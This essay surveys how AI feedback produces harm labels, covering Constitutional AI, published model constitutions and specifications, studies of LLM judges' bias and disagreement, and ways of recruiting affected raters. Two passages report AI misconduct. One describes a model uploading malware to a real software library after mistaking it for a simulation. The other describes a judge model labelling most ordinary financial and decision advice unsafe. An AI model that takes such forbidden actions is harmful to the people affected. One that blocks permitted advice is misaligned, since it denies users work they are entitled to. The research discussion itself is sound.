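The first stage of training teaches a model from corrected replies:

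1. An assistant trained only to be helpful gets a prompt from a red-team attack, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Its first reply is usually harmful.
2. An instruction tells the assistant to identify what is harmful in its reply. It writes a critique, for instance that hacking the Wi-Fi invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. A second instruction tells it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content.
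4. The critique and revision happen four times in all, each time under one of 16 principles drawn at random.
5. A language model that has had no assistant training learns from the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were generally less harmful. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop. The first revision refuses, says that theft is illegal and suggests food banks. The fourth critique objects that mentioning that theft is illegal may be too intense for young children, probably because the randomly drawn principle was about children. The final version no longer mentions it.

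The second stage produces the harm labels. The newly trained model generates two replies to each prompt. The researchers then give a feedback model the conversation, a principle from a second set of 16, and the two replies as options A and B, and it has to choose one. They rescale its probabilities for A and B to add up to 1. If it gives 0.30 to A and 0.10 to B, the label is 75 per cent for A. Unlike a crowdworker's click, this label shows how close the choice was.

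A preference model learns from 182,831 comparisons about harm made by an AI and 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness made by humans. Reinforcement learning then works as it does with human labels.

In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. This improved its accuracy on test questions but pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the resulting assistants gave more extreme replies. The researchers therefore kept every label between 40 and 60 per cent, which improved the assistants' behaviour but removed most of the information about how clear each choice was. A 60 per cent preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the feedback model is confident about two pairs of replies, one containing a reply that could get someone killed and the other a reply that is slightly rude, both bad replies can end up scoring the same amount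 below the alternative.

### What the principles reward

Because the principles are published, readers can examine the criteria given to the model, which they can't do with crowdworkers' unexplained choices. Of the 16 principles for choosing between replies, five include good manners as a criterion, using words such as "polite", "friendly" and "cordial", and two of those five don't mention harm or ethics. Two principles mention illegal activity and one mentions physical harm. None mentions injury to anyone outside the conversation, although one of the critique instructions in the first stage refers to harm to "either the human or others".

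The label on the flatmate pair could therefore depend on which principle is drawn. A principle for choosing the most respectful and cordial reply favours the polite accusation, while one about illegal or unethical activity favours the insulting refusal. Suppose the five principles about manners favoured the accusation and the other eleven favoured the refusal. The refusal would win 69 per cent of the time and have a lead of about 0.79, much as if seven in ten raters had chosen it.

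This exact pair would rarely come up, because the first stage had already taught the model to avoid both abuse and compliance. Most pairs probably contained two fairly civil replies, and manners are a reasonable way to choose between two civil refusals. The principles are less suitable for judging polite replies that do harm, the kind of harmful reply a well-mannered assistant is most likely to produce. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen the principles ad hoc for research, and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

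### The people who remain

The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight. This is true of the harm labels used in training, but the paper also explains how people influenced the rest of the process.

| Part of the process | People whose judgment it contains |
|---|---|
| Principles and worked examples | Anthropic's researchers |
| Red-team prompts | Crowdworkers wrote 42,496, and a model generated 140,335 more from examples |
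| Helpfulness labels | Crowdworkers, who made 135,296 comparisons |
| The feedback model's idea of harm | The authors of the text it first learned from |
| Tests of the finished assistants | Workers from Surge AI, who made 8,135 comparisons about harm |

The people who wrote the training text may matter most, although nobody can survey them. If a principle is to choose the less harmful reply, the feedback model has to interpret "harmful", and it learned what that word means largely from this text.

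Workers from Surge AI preferred the assistants trained on AI labels to those trained on human harm labels, but the test favoured the AI labels. The researchers told the workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The crowdworkers who had supplied the older harm labels had no such instruction, and their choices probably rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered the scores of the assistants trained on those older labels. The test shows that AI labels made with a better aim beat human labels made with a worse one, but it can't show that a model judges harm better than people who have the same instructions.

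The researchers also tested whether models could recognise harm. One test used 254 red-team conversations that the attacker and an independent reviewer had both given the lowest or the highest possible harm score. With middling scores excluded, a model could do well without being good at difficult cases. A harder set of 217 comparisons included subtle ones, but the researchers wrote the answers themselves, so it measured agreement with Anthropic's staff.

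### Newer constitutions and specifications

Anthropic began training its Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that also explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible replies. Anthropic says this data can help train future versions, so Claude still learns what to avoid partly from a model's judgments.

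Models now contribute to the standard too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude for comments. Those comments could help find passages that a model would misread. But if the earlier versions underestimated some kind of injury, they would be unlikely to point out that the document neglects it.

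According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen people from outside Anthropic also reviewed its constitution, including two teachers at Harvard Law School, a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says its constitution does not come from the governed, as a legal constitution does. The reviewers bring knowledge that most crowdworkers lack, but they are a small and unusually educated group.

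A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it correctly. The Harvard Gazette describes a case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded malware to a real public software library after wrongly concluding that it was using a simulated internet. This arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. The main problem was the model's mistake about whether real people could be affected, rather than the wording of the rule. An AI feedback model that reads a request about the flatmate has to make a similar judgment from text alone.

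OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also uses public feedback. One of its goals is to prevent serious harm to "users or others", which explicitly covers people other than the user, such as the flatmate.

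The Spec also separates some offence from harm. Users can override the default rule against abuse, so a user who asks for a humorous insult can usually have one, but they can't override the rule against helping someone make a bomb. In effect, users can accept offence to themselves but can't consent to danger on behalf of other people. This distinction is less clear in Anthropic's 2022 principles, which often put toxicity and danger in the same sentence.

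One of OpenAI's examples shows how much the company's own judgment still matters. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the correct reply provides the plan, and the incorrect one first asks for an ethical justification. An AI grader that followed this example would mark down a reply that raised ethical concerns, such as the health of future smokers, who aren't part of the conversation. The rule is defensible because selling tobacco is legal and OpenAI wants users to have wide freedom. But someone who counts the effects of a legal product as harm can at least see where the company disagrees.

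OpenAI deliberately leaves its training recipes out of the Spec, so readers can't tell from it how many harm labels come from AI models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. A good result would show that a model behaves as OpenAI intended, but not that the Spec is right about tobacco.

### Whose sense of offence do models match?

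Models still have to interpret a long constitution, and they may do so more like some people than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared how 23 open-weight models and 971 human raters, whose gender, age, race and education were recorded, rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They excluded the safety ratings in the same collection because those used a different scale, so the results concern social judgments about wording and provide little direct evidence about who would get hurt.

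For each text, the researchers compared the ratings from a group of people with the probabilities that a model gave to the five points of the scale. They calculated how far the model's probabilities would have to move, on average, to match the group's ratings. Moving from 1 to 3 counts as two steps, and the longest possible move is four. The score is

similarity = 1 − (average steps moved / 4),

so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale. In one example, four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about laws on women's bodies. Two gave it the lowest rating, one the middle rating and one the highest. When the researchers told a Llama model to answer as a woman, it put 84 per cent of its probability on the lowest rating. Matching the women would take an average move of 1.3 steps, so the similarity is about 0.67.

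When given no instructions about identity, the models were generally closest to White raters and to raters with a college degree. Base models have only learned to predict text, while instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests. The paper is inconsistent about whether all or only most of the instruction-tuned models leaned towards White raters. The average gap between the models' similarity to White raters and to Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Multiplied by four, these gaps are about 0.36 and 0.19 of a step. The similarity gap between men and women was less than 0.01.

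Some of the racial gap may come from the number of raters in each group. Suppose Black and White people are all equally likely to rate a comment 2 or 3, and a model predicts exactly that. The model scores close to 1 against a large group of White raters, but only 0.875 against a single Black rater, because that rater must choose one number and the prediction is then off by half a point. This produces a gap of about 0.125 even though the two groups hold identical opinions.

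The texts had only about six ratings each, so this is a real concern. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the numbers of raters, the gaps shrank, but the instruction-tuned models and most of the base models kept the same order. The evidence supports a lean towards White raters, but the lean is probably smaller than 0.089 and 0.047 suggest. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite earlier work by Schäfer and colleagues (2025), who found that two proprietary models were furthest from Black raters as well.

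### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A developer might try to correct this lean by telling the model to answer as a member of another group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this moved base models slightly closer to every group but often moved instruction-tuned models away from minority groups. On offensiveness, telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person reduced their similarity to Black raters by 0.074. The drop was 0.087 for Black women.

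The next table shows why. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and the second column shows how each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the average of all raters. If the instruction worked perfectly, the two columns would be about the same.

| Group | Actual difference from the average | Change when instruction-tuned models answered as the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
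| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated how much more offence Black raters perceived. They also produced a difference for women, whose actual ratings were almost exactly average. The researchers reasonably call this a stereotype. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but were no better at rating from a particular group's point of view.

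A company that wants the opinions of Black women should therefore ask Black women.

### Stereotypes that models rate as less harmful

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked people and models about harm more directly in *StereoTales*. Two members of the team also worked on *RealHarm*, the collection of real chatbot failures. The researchers had 23 models write short stories in ten languages, each about a character with one specified trait, and recorded which other traits the models added. They found 1,580 combinations of traits that appeared unusually often. For example, twelve of the models tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance.

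A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each combination reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each one. All 23 models answered the same question. The average ratings from people and models correlated at 0.64, so the two groups broadly agreed about which stereotypes were worse.

The models' ratings were 0.11 points lower than people's overall. Le Jeune and colleagues call the models "more conservative", meaning that they reported less harm. The models gave ratings between 0.13 and 0.31 points lower than people did to stereotypes about age, marital status, politics, education, urban or rural life, employment, income, religion and immigration. They rated stereotypes about gender 0.12 points higher.

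The researchers suggest that models are overcautious about the traits that fairness research has usually studied and less sensitive to others. This explains the results for gender well, but British equality law also protects age and religion, and the models rated stereotypes about both as less harmful. The figures for each trait also overlap, because the researchers counted each combination under both of its traits. For example, a stereotype linking Jewish people to high incomes affects the results for religion and for income.

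These gaps are all less than a third of a point, and the panel is only one possible reference. Nearly 90 per cent of its members were White, and the researchers warn that British raters may miss stereotypes that matter in other countries. The models could be right about some of the combinations where they differed from the panel.

Some providers' models were stricter than others overall, but after the researchers adjusted for this, models from American, European and Chinese companies differed from people in similar ways. This consistency is more worrying than the size of the differences, because a developer who replaces one feedback model with another may keep the same bias.

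Education, employment and income were also among the most common traits in the harmful stereotypes the models wrote. A model that judges its own replies is therefore likely to underestimate harm on some of the subjects where it causes the most. These stereotypes can harm people outside the conversation without insulting them, as in the biased rental summaries.

### Judges disagree about advice and decisions

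A judge that is insensitive to stereotypes might also struggle with other harm that looks ordinary. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six LLM judges on two kinds of conversation. One involved advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as whether to hire someone or extend a visa. The other involved violence, self-harm, crime and similarly obvious dangers. GPT-4o-Mini wrote all the replies, and the judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each one.

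The table gives four of the results for English. Alpha, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance.

| Question | Advice and decisions: agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |

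The judges' raw agreement on whether advice and decisions were safe was 74 per cent, which was no better than chance would predict. Part of the reason was that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these replies unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were much more lenient. This looks more like a different rule than random error. A company that used Haiku for harm labels would train a far more cautious financial assistant than one that used GPT-4o-Mini.

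GPT-4o-Mini gave the same safety verdict, almost certainly "safe", to all of its own replies about advice and decisions, in English and in all five translations. The verdicts were consistent, but a developer could not use them to tell which replies were dangerous.

Other judges' verdicts changed with the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rated one reply safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, although neither version had any. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of its judgments, they found that it was better at detecting suitable content than missing content. This is a serious weakness when harm doesn't look offensive. A confident estimate of someone's credit score contains no alarming words but is dangerous because of what it leaves out.

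There is reason for some caution about the better results for violence. The replies in that group were mostly refusals or standard safety warnings, so the judges mainly had to recognise that a refusal was safe. If GPT-4o-Mini had written real instructions for an attack, the judges' agreement might have been higher or lower. The group also had only 56 English conversations, compared with 300 about advice and decisions.

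The study had no correct answers to compare with the judges' verdicts, so it measured consistency, not accuracy. The judges were also mostly smaller or cheaper models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models may do better. But when six judges disagree about whether a reply is safe, some must be wrong by any single standard. The person with the most to lose from a hiring or visa decision is also an absent party, who may never see the conversation. On this evidence, a developer shouldn't assume that an AI feedback model will protect that person just because it reliably approves of refusals to discuss violence.

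### Does the case for AI feedback hold up?

Scale is the easiest advantage of AI feedback to confirm. Bai and colleagues used a model to produce 182,831 comparisons about harm, roughly four times as many as Anthropic had collected from people. A model can also label rare subjects that no crowdworker raised, if someone writes or generates the prompts.

More labels don't add more points of view, though. If a feedback model counts as one rater, and two of its labels have a correlation of 0.05, the formula for repeated labels gives

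182,831 / (1 + 182,830 × 0.05) ≈ 20.

The whole set would then be as informative about average opinion as labels from 20 separate people giving one label each. If 50 people labeled 600 replies each, the equivalent number would be about 970. This comparison somewhat understates how informative the model's labels are, because the model learned from many people's writing and its answers vary with the principles.

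Consistency has a similar drawback. A feedback model doesn't get tired, piecework doesn't make it hurry, and in *StereoTales* the models disagreed with each other less than people did. But people's independent mistakes partly cancel out, while an error that every model shares will remain however many models a company combines. Combining models also doesn't resolve their disagreements about financial advice, which arise because they seem to apply different rules. A majority vote of the six judges would have overruled Haiku without establishing whether Haiku was right.

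The strongest argument for AI feedback is probably that its principles are explicit. Anyone can read Anthropic's 16 principles and notice that none mentions injury to people outside the conversation. Anthropic could add one that does and have a model relabel every pair, whereas with crowdworkers it would have to collect new labels. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles after their assistants became too accusatory, and the replies seemed to improve.

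The exact wording can matter a great deal. In another test from *StereoTales*, forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful stereotypes in the models' stories, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. A principle about absent parties would need the same kind of testing, with pairs like the flatmate example, to see whether it changes the labels. Even if it does, a model that doesn't know how employers treat accusations can follow the principle carefully and still choose the wrong reply.

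AI feedback spares people some unpleasant work. The Surge AI workers made less than a fifth as many harm comparisons as Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers, but they still had to provoke the assistants, including one that was trained only to be helpful and grew more harmful during training. The red-team prompts came from people who had already done the same kind of work.

When fewer people read harmful replies, they also have fewer chances to notice a new danger. Bai and colleagues worried that their method would make it easier to release systems that people had not thoroughly tested or observed. Companies could have people read a sample of the replies that the feedback model approved, which would reduce this risk without a return to mass labelling. For subjects such as hiring, credit and tenancy, the sample should include polite replies with nothing obviously wrong, because the feedback model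 is most likely to approve those by mistake.

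## What changes when the people affected do the judging?

A developer who has people rate some of the replies can recruit raters from the group that a reply would hurt. These raters may recognise a danger that others miss. But they are often a small part of the pool, and the usual ways of combining labels give small groups little influence.

### What averaging does to a small group

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant how to choose between applicants for a flat. Reply A scolds the landlord and refuses to help. Reply B politely recommends turning away anyone who receives housing benefit. Ninety per cent of the raters don't receive housing benefit, and 70 per cent of that group judge B less harmful, perhaps because A is rude. Only 10 per cent of the raters who do receive it agree.

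Across the whole pool, 64 per cent call B less harmful (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1). A preference model trained on these labels would score B about 0.58 above A. If recipients gave half the labels and everyone judged as before, the share would fall to 40 per cent and B would score about 0.41 below A.

| Recipients' share of the labels | Labels that call B less harmful | Score of B minus score of A |
|---|---|---|
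| None | 70% | +0.85 |
| 10% | 64% | +0.58 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| All | 10% | −2.20 |

Training favours A only if recipients give more than a third of the labels. Hiring several raters for each pair doesn't help much if they come from the same pool, because 59 per cent of five-person panels would include no recipient. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) makes a similar point about older adults. Their views on ageing can differ from those of crowdworkers, who are mostly younger, and a majority vote hides the difference.

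Equal shares would give a tenth of the population half the influence, which would be a poor way to measure public opinion. Equal shares make more sense if the developer wants to know what effect the reply would have, because recipients know how hard it is to find a flat when landlords turn them away and so, in Coyne's terms, would be giving evidence about facts.

### Preferences without their strength

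A preference model receives the raters' choices but usually nothing about who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a choice but never reaches the model "hidden context". Whether a rater receives housing benefit is one example. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of replies compared equally often, a preference model puts replies in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival ranked below. For replies, the equivalent is

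Borda count = average, over the other replies, of the share of raters who prefer this one.

With only two replies, the majority's choice wins, but a third reply can change the result. Suppose reply C is a civil refusal that explains how to choose tenants fairly. Sixty per cent of raters rank B first, C second and A last. The other 40 per cent, whom B would harm, rank C first, A second and B last.

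| Reply | Share who prefer it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A, rude refusal | 40% over B, 0% over C | 20% |
| B, polite discrimination | 60% over A, 60% over C | 60% |
| C, civil refusal | 100% over A, 40% over B | 70% |

C wins, although 60 per cent of raters prefer B to C. The rule helps the smaller group here because its members put B last. If they were only 10 per cent of the raters, B would win by 90 to 55. The majority could also make B win by falsely ranking C last, which would leave B at 60 per cent and lower C to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

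Real harmlessness data don't exactly meet the conditions of the proof. Raters compare replies to the same conversation and often see only two, so the result describes a tendency.

Neither a majority vote nor a Borda count measures how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. If 80 per cent of users lose one point of convenience when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 50, the average gain is 9.2 points. But four comparisons in five go against mentioning it, so the preference model learns to favour leaving it out. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

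Counting how strongly people feel has its own risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that ignores strength of feeling limits those people's influence, but it also limits the influence of the student who needs the grant.

They propose a preference model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign of hidden context, and a cautious developer can judge a reply by the bottom of its range. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, without labels showing whether a rater had judged helpfulness or harm. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. With cautious scoring, the best version of the new model did so 13.4 per cent of the time, but it was about two points less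 accurate at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts.

In principle, cautious scoring could also protect the recipients of housing benefit, because a reply that a tenth of raters find very harmful should have a low bottom score. But the hidden difference between raters in this test was which question they answered, not who they were. The method also can't show whether a dissenting tenth of raters are at risk or just careless, so a developer has to ask them.

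### Raters from the group under attack

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tried this at Google in *STAR* (2024). In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Each was given a rule to make the model break and, for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, such as Black women. Two raters from the targeted group then judged on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained why. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third member of the group read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals judged the conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

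To find out whether matching made a difference, the researchers also gave some of the conversations to people outside the targeted group.

| Rule | Members who said the model broke it | Outsiders who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30 per cent in one place and 39 per cent in another. Neither fits with 41 per cent for each rule, so the separate figures are safer to use. Only 17 per cent of conversations went to both members and outsiders, so some of the nine-point gap could come from differences between the conversations.

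The written explanations are more informative than the size of the gap. Members more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's hateful statement. They were also more likely to treat a refusal or disclaimer as a sign that the model had kept to the rule. So outsiders apparently relied more on visible signals, while members noticed meanings that no single word conveyed. This is some evidence that matching can make labels depend less on offensive wording.

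Red-teamers who targeted their own group were not significantly more or less successful than those who targeted other groups. On this evidence, a company with few members of a group available should ask them to judge replies and have other people write the attacks.

Often there are too few group members even for that. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to predict those members' ratings instead. One part of their system reads a post and names the group it targets. The other part, trained on people's ratings, uses a rater's background and answers to a short survey about their experiences online to estimate how offensive they would find the post, from 0 to 4.

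The system predicted the targeted group's rating with an average error of 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. It was also better at predicting how much members would disagree, which helps a company find the posts that most need a human reader. But it identified exactly the right groups for only 58 of 100 test posts. Only five people had rated each post, so the "group's rating" must often have come from one or two members.

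The predictor learned from ratings by actual group members, so it has a better basis than a chatbot told to answer as a Black woman. But Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details barely helped predict new raters' labels, so the predictor may not work as well elsewhere. Fleisig and colleagues say that such predictions are no substitute for recruiting people from minority groups, and suggest using them to decide which posts to send to those people.

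### Broad panels

When a reply could hurt many kinds of people, a company may not know which group its raters should come from. It can instead recruit a broad panel and hope it includes the people at risk. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects of their choice and scored the replies. Samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity.

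The researchers used these scores to test how much the choice of panel matters. They repeatedly drew a panel, picked the model that it rated highest, and calculated how well that model suited other people in the same country. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people generally disliked. In the American sample, models picked by panels of 100 White people suited the whole population slightly better than models picked by representative panels of 100, but they suited people who weren't White less well.

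No model pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when people chose between four.

One response is to give different people different models. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same data to study fine-tuning for individual users. Personalisation could help the student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant, but it doesn't help anyone other than the user. A model tailored to the person who wants to accuse a former flatmate might be more likely to write the accusation. PRISM has the same limitation, because its participants scored conversations they had started themselves. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences can conflict with the interests of others.

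They also describe participation as still "thin", since the people who supply feedback seldom share in the profits. Despite its reach, the panel was mostly White, Western and educated, and everyone on it spoke English.

### Principles from the public

People can also take part by writing the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults which principles an AI should follow. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

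To avoid a simple majority vote, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share who agree in group 1 × share who agree in group 2.

If 70 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores only 0.07, even if the second group is so small that 64 per cent of all participants agree. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, which two groups would reach if 85 per cent of each agreed.

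This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. The software would put housing benefit recipients who voted like everyone else on most subjects into one of the two large groups, where their objection to a statement would count for little. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match it on race because their survey company didn't track it.

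Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and race, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. This suggests that public input can change how a trained model behaves, and here it probably helped some groups harmed by stereotypes. But they didn't directly measure whether the first model followed the public's principles, and a bias test doesn't measure harms such as losing a home or a job.

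OpenAI left more of the decision to its own staff. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read five to 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each prompt, and explained their choices. A language model also ranked the replies, using the company's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were over political speech, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. The model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training and not from the Spec.

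Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about opinion but had no authority. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

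The company had a fair reason to keep the final decision in-house. Participants judged one prompt at a time, so they ranked erotic replies, for example, without considering children's safety, or whether a permissive rule on political content would let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Staff considered such risks in their review, so in this case they were supposed to protect people who were not taking part from the public's preferences. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well they did this.

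### Local raters and two separate labels

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test set that relies on local knowledge from the start. Teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote prompts about local laws, religions and customs. Each prompt combines a short text with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" and a photograph of a clock. The set contains 6,448 prompts, including translations. For a sample of the prompts, three people with experience of the place judged each model's reply.

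These raters labelled whether each reply was safe, meaning it did not encourage or enable material harm, illegal acts or physical danger in that place. They separately labelled whether it was culturally appropriate. Encouraging someone to give a clock as a gift is safe but inappropriate in Chinese culture, because "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral" in Chinese. Encouraging a traveller to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore is unsafe because importing one is illegal there.

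Most harm labels combine these questions. With two labels, a rater could mark the message accusing the flatmate as unsafe and the insulting refusal as safe but inappropriate. The division isn't perfect, because the safety categories include hate speech, and some illegal acts have no obvious victim. Even so, the two labels would let a developer train a model to avoid injury without treating every breach of manners as equally serious.

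Agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts and only about 0.5 for Korean ones. The language may not explain this gap, because different people rated the two sets, and those who rated the Korean-language prompts also co-wrote the paper.

High agreement may also mean that the raters had a lot in common. The four people who rated the Hindi prompts were all Hindu, and so were the four who rated the Tamil prompts in India. Singapore had Malay and Tamil groups but no Chinese group, although Chinese Singaporeans are the country's largest ethnic group. If a Hindi reply endangered or insulted Muslims, only Hindus would label it. Parrish and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend sampling communities within each country.

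The Pluralis team also built an automated judge from several language models to copy the local raters' decisions. When it judged models that seldom gave unsafe answers, it missed 61 to 68 per cent of the violations that people had found. Developers of a fairly safe model who relied on this judge alone would therefore miss most of the violations that local raters could find. Pluralis is a test set, and the team has not yet shown that training on local labels makes a model safer.

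### Does membership make someone a good judge?

Members of the same group often disagree. In *STAR*, agreement between raters was about 0.5 across all the rules, and in the lynching conversation from DICES, 30 per cent of Black raters did not call the reply unsafe. A company that hires one Black rater to represent Black users could easily get a view that most of those users reject.

This is a good argument against hiring a single spokesperson, but not for ignoring the group, because Black raters were still about twice as likely as White raters to object to that reply. A developer can recruit several members and keep all their answers. Weidinger and colleagues went further by asking raters for their reasons, and found that some disagreements were about the instructions, such as whether a story containing a stereotype broke the rule against stereotypes. Clearer instructions could settle such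 disagreements without anyone changing their view of harm.

A harder problem is that the rater is almost never the person harmed. This matters least for hate speech and stereotypes, which can hurt people for belonging to a group. A Muslim rater can reasonably judge what a claim about Muslims does to Muslims. But nobody accused the flatmate of theft because of age, sex or ethnicity, so a rater who shares all three with the flatmate may know nothing useful about false accusations.

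Developers would do better to recruit raters by experience. Someone who lost a job after a false complaint knows how quickly an employer can act, and a personnel manager knows how often employers ignore such complaints. They would probably give different answers, since the first has lived through the worst outcome and the second has seen many milder ones. A developer needs both to estimate how likely and how serious the damage is. The doctors and fact-checkers in *STAR* are a precedent, but it had no raters chosen because of something that had happened to them.

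The same reply can put two groups at risk. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a text claiming that members of one group hurt another. Suppose a user asks for a public warning that names a suspected abuser. Publishing it could protect future victims or ruin an innocent person, and a panel of abuse survivors would probably weigh those risks differently from a panel of people who had faced false accusations. Giving affected people more influence doesn't settle the disagreement, because the developer still has to decide how much weight each group gets. Publishing the weights in advance would at least let both groups object.

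### People whom a company cannot recruit

Some absent parties, such as children, can't become raters. PRISM and Pluralis accepted only adults, for good reasons, and a child can't be expected to judge whether a reply would help someone groom children. People not yet born could suffer from a pollutant released today, and animals could suffer from bad advice on how to keep them. DICES asked its raters about harm to animals, but people had to answer on the animals' behalf.

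Representatives can fill part of the gap. A child protection worker has seen how adults gain a child's trust, and a vet can tell whether a diet would make a dog ill. Written rules about danger to children or animals also help. But with both methods, the person or animal affected can't correct a mistake. If a panel of adults misjudges what frightens children, a researcher could at least talk to some children or their parents. Future people can't object to a representative who discounts their interests, so a developer would have to rely on evidence about the physical effects and a published decision about how much they matter.

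### The cost of taking part

Matching raters to the group under attack also means that members of that group have to read more of the abuse aimed at them. Suppose ten of a company's 100 raters belong to a group, and 1,000 conversations attack that group. If each conversation needs two labels, every rater would read 20 conversations if the work were shared equally, but with matching the ten members would read 200 each and the other raters none.

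Companies can reduce the strain. Weidinger and colleagues paid raters by time, so they had no reason to rush, and gave them breaks and chances to opt out. One of the two firms that supplied raters for Pluralis asks for consent before sensitive work and offers confidential help at any hour. The other limits screen time, rotates tasks and employs counsellors. These descriptions come from the firms, and raters may describe the conditions differently, as they did in Nairobi.

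A company can also ask members of a group for fewer labels, since it doesn't need ten of them to confirm that an open call for violence against them is harmful. A predictor like the one Fleisig and colleagues built could send them only the cases on which they are likely to disagree with other raters. It would sometimes miss some of these, particularly when it failed to recognise the target, so members should still see a small random sample of the rest.

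Fleisig and colleagues point out that in a country that persecutes a group, its members may not be safe if they identify themselves and label data. Counselling and better pay don't remove that risk. The company could ask members who live abroad, but those who left years ago may not know which phrases or accusations now put people at home in danger.
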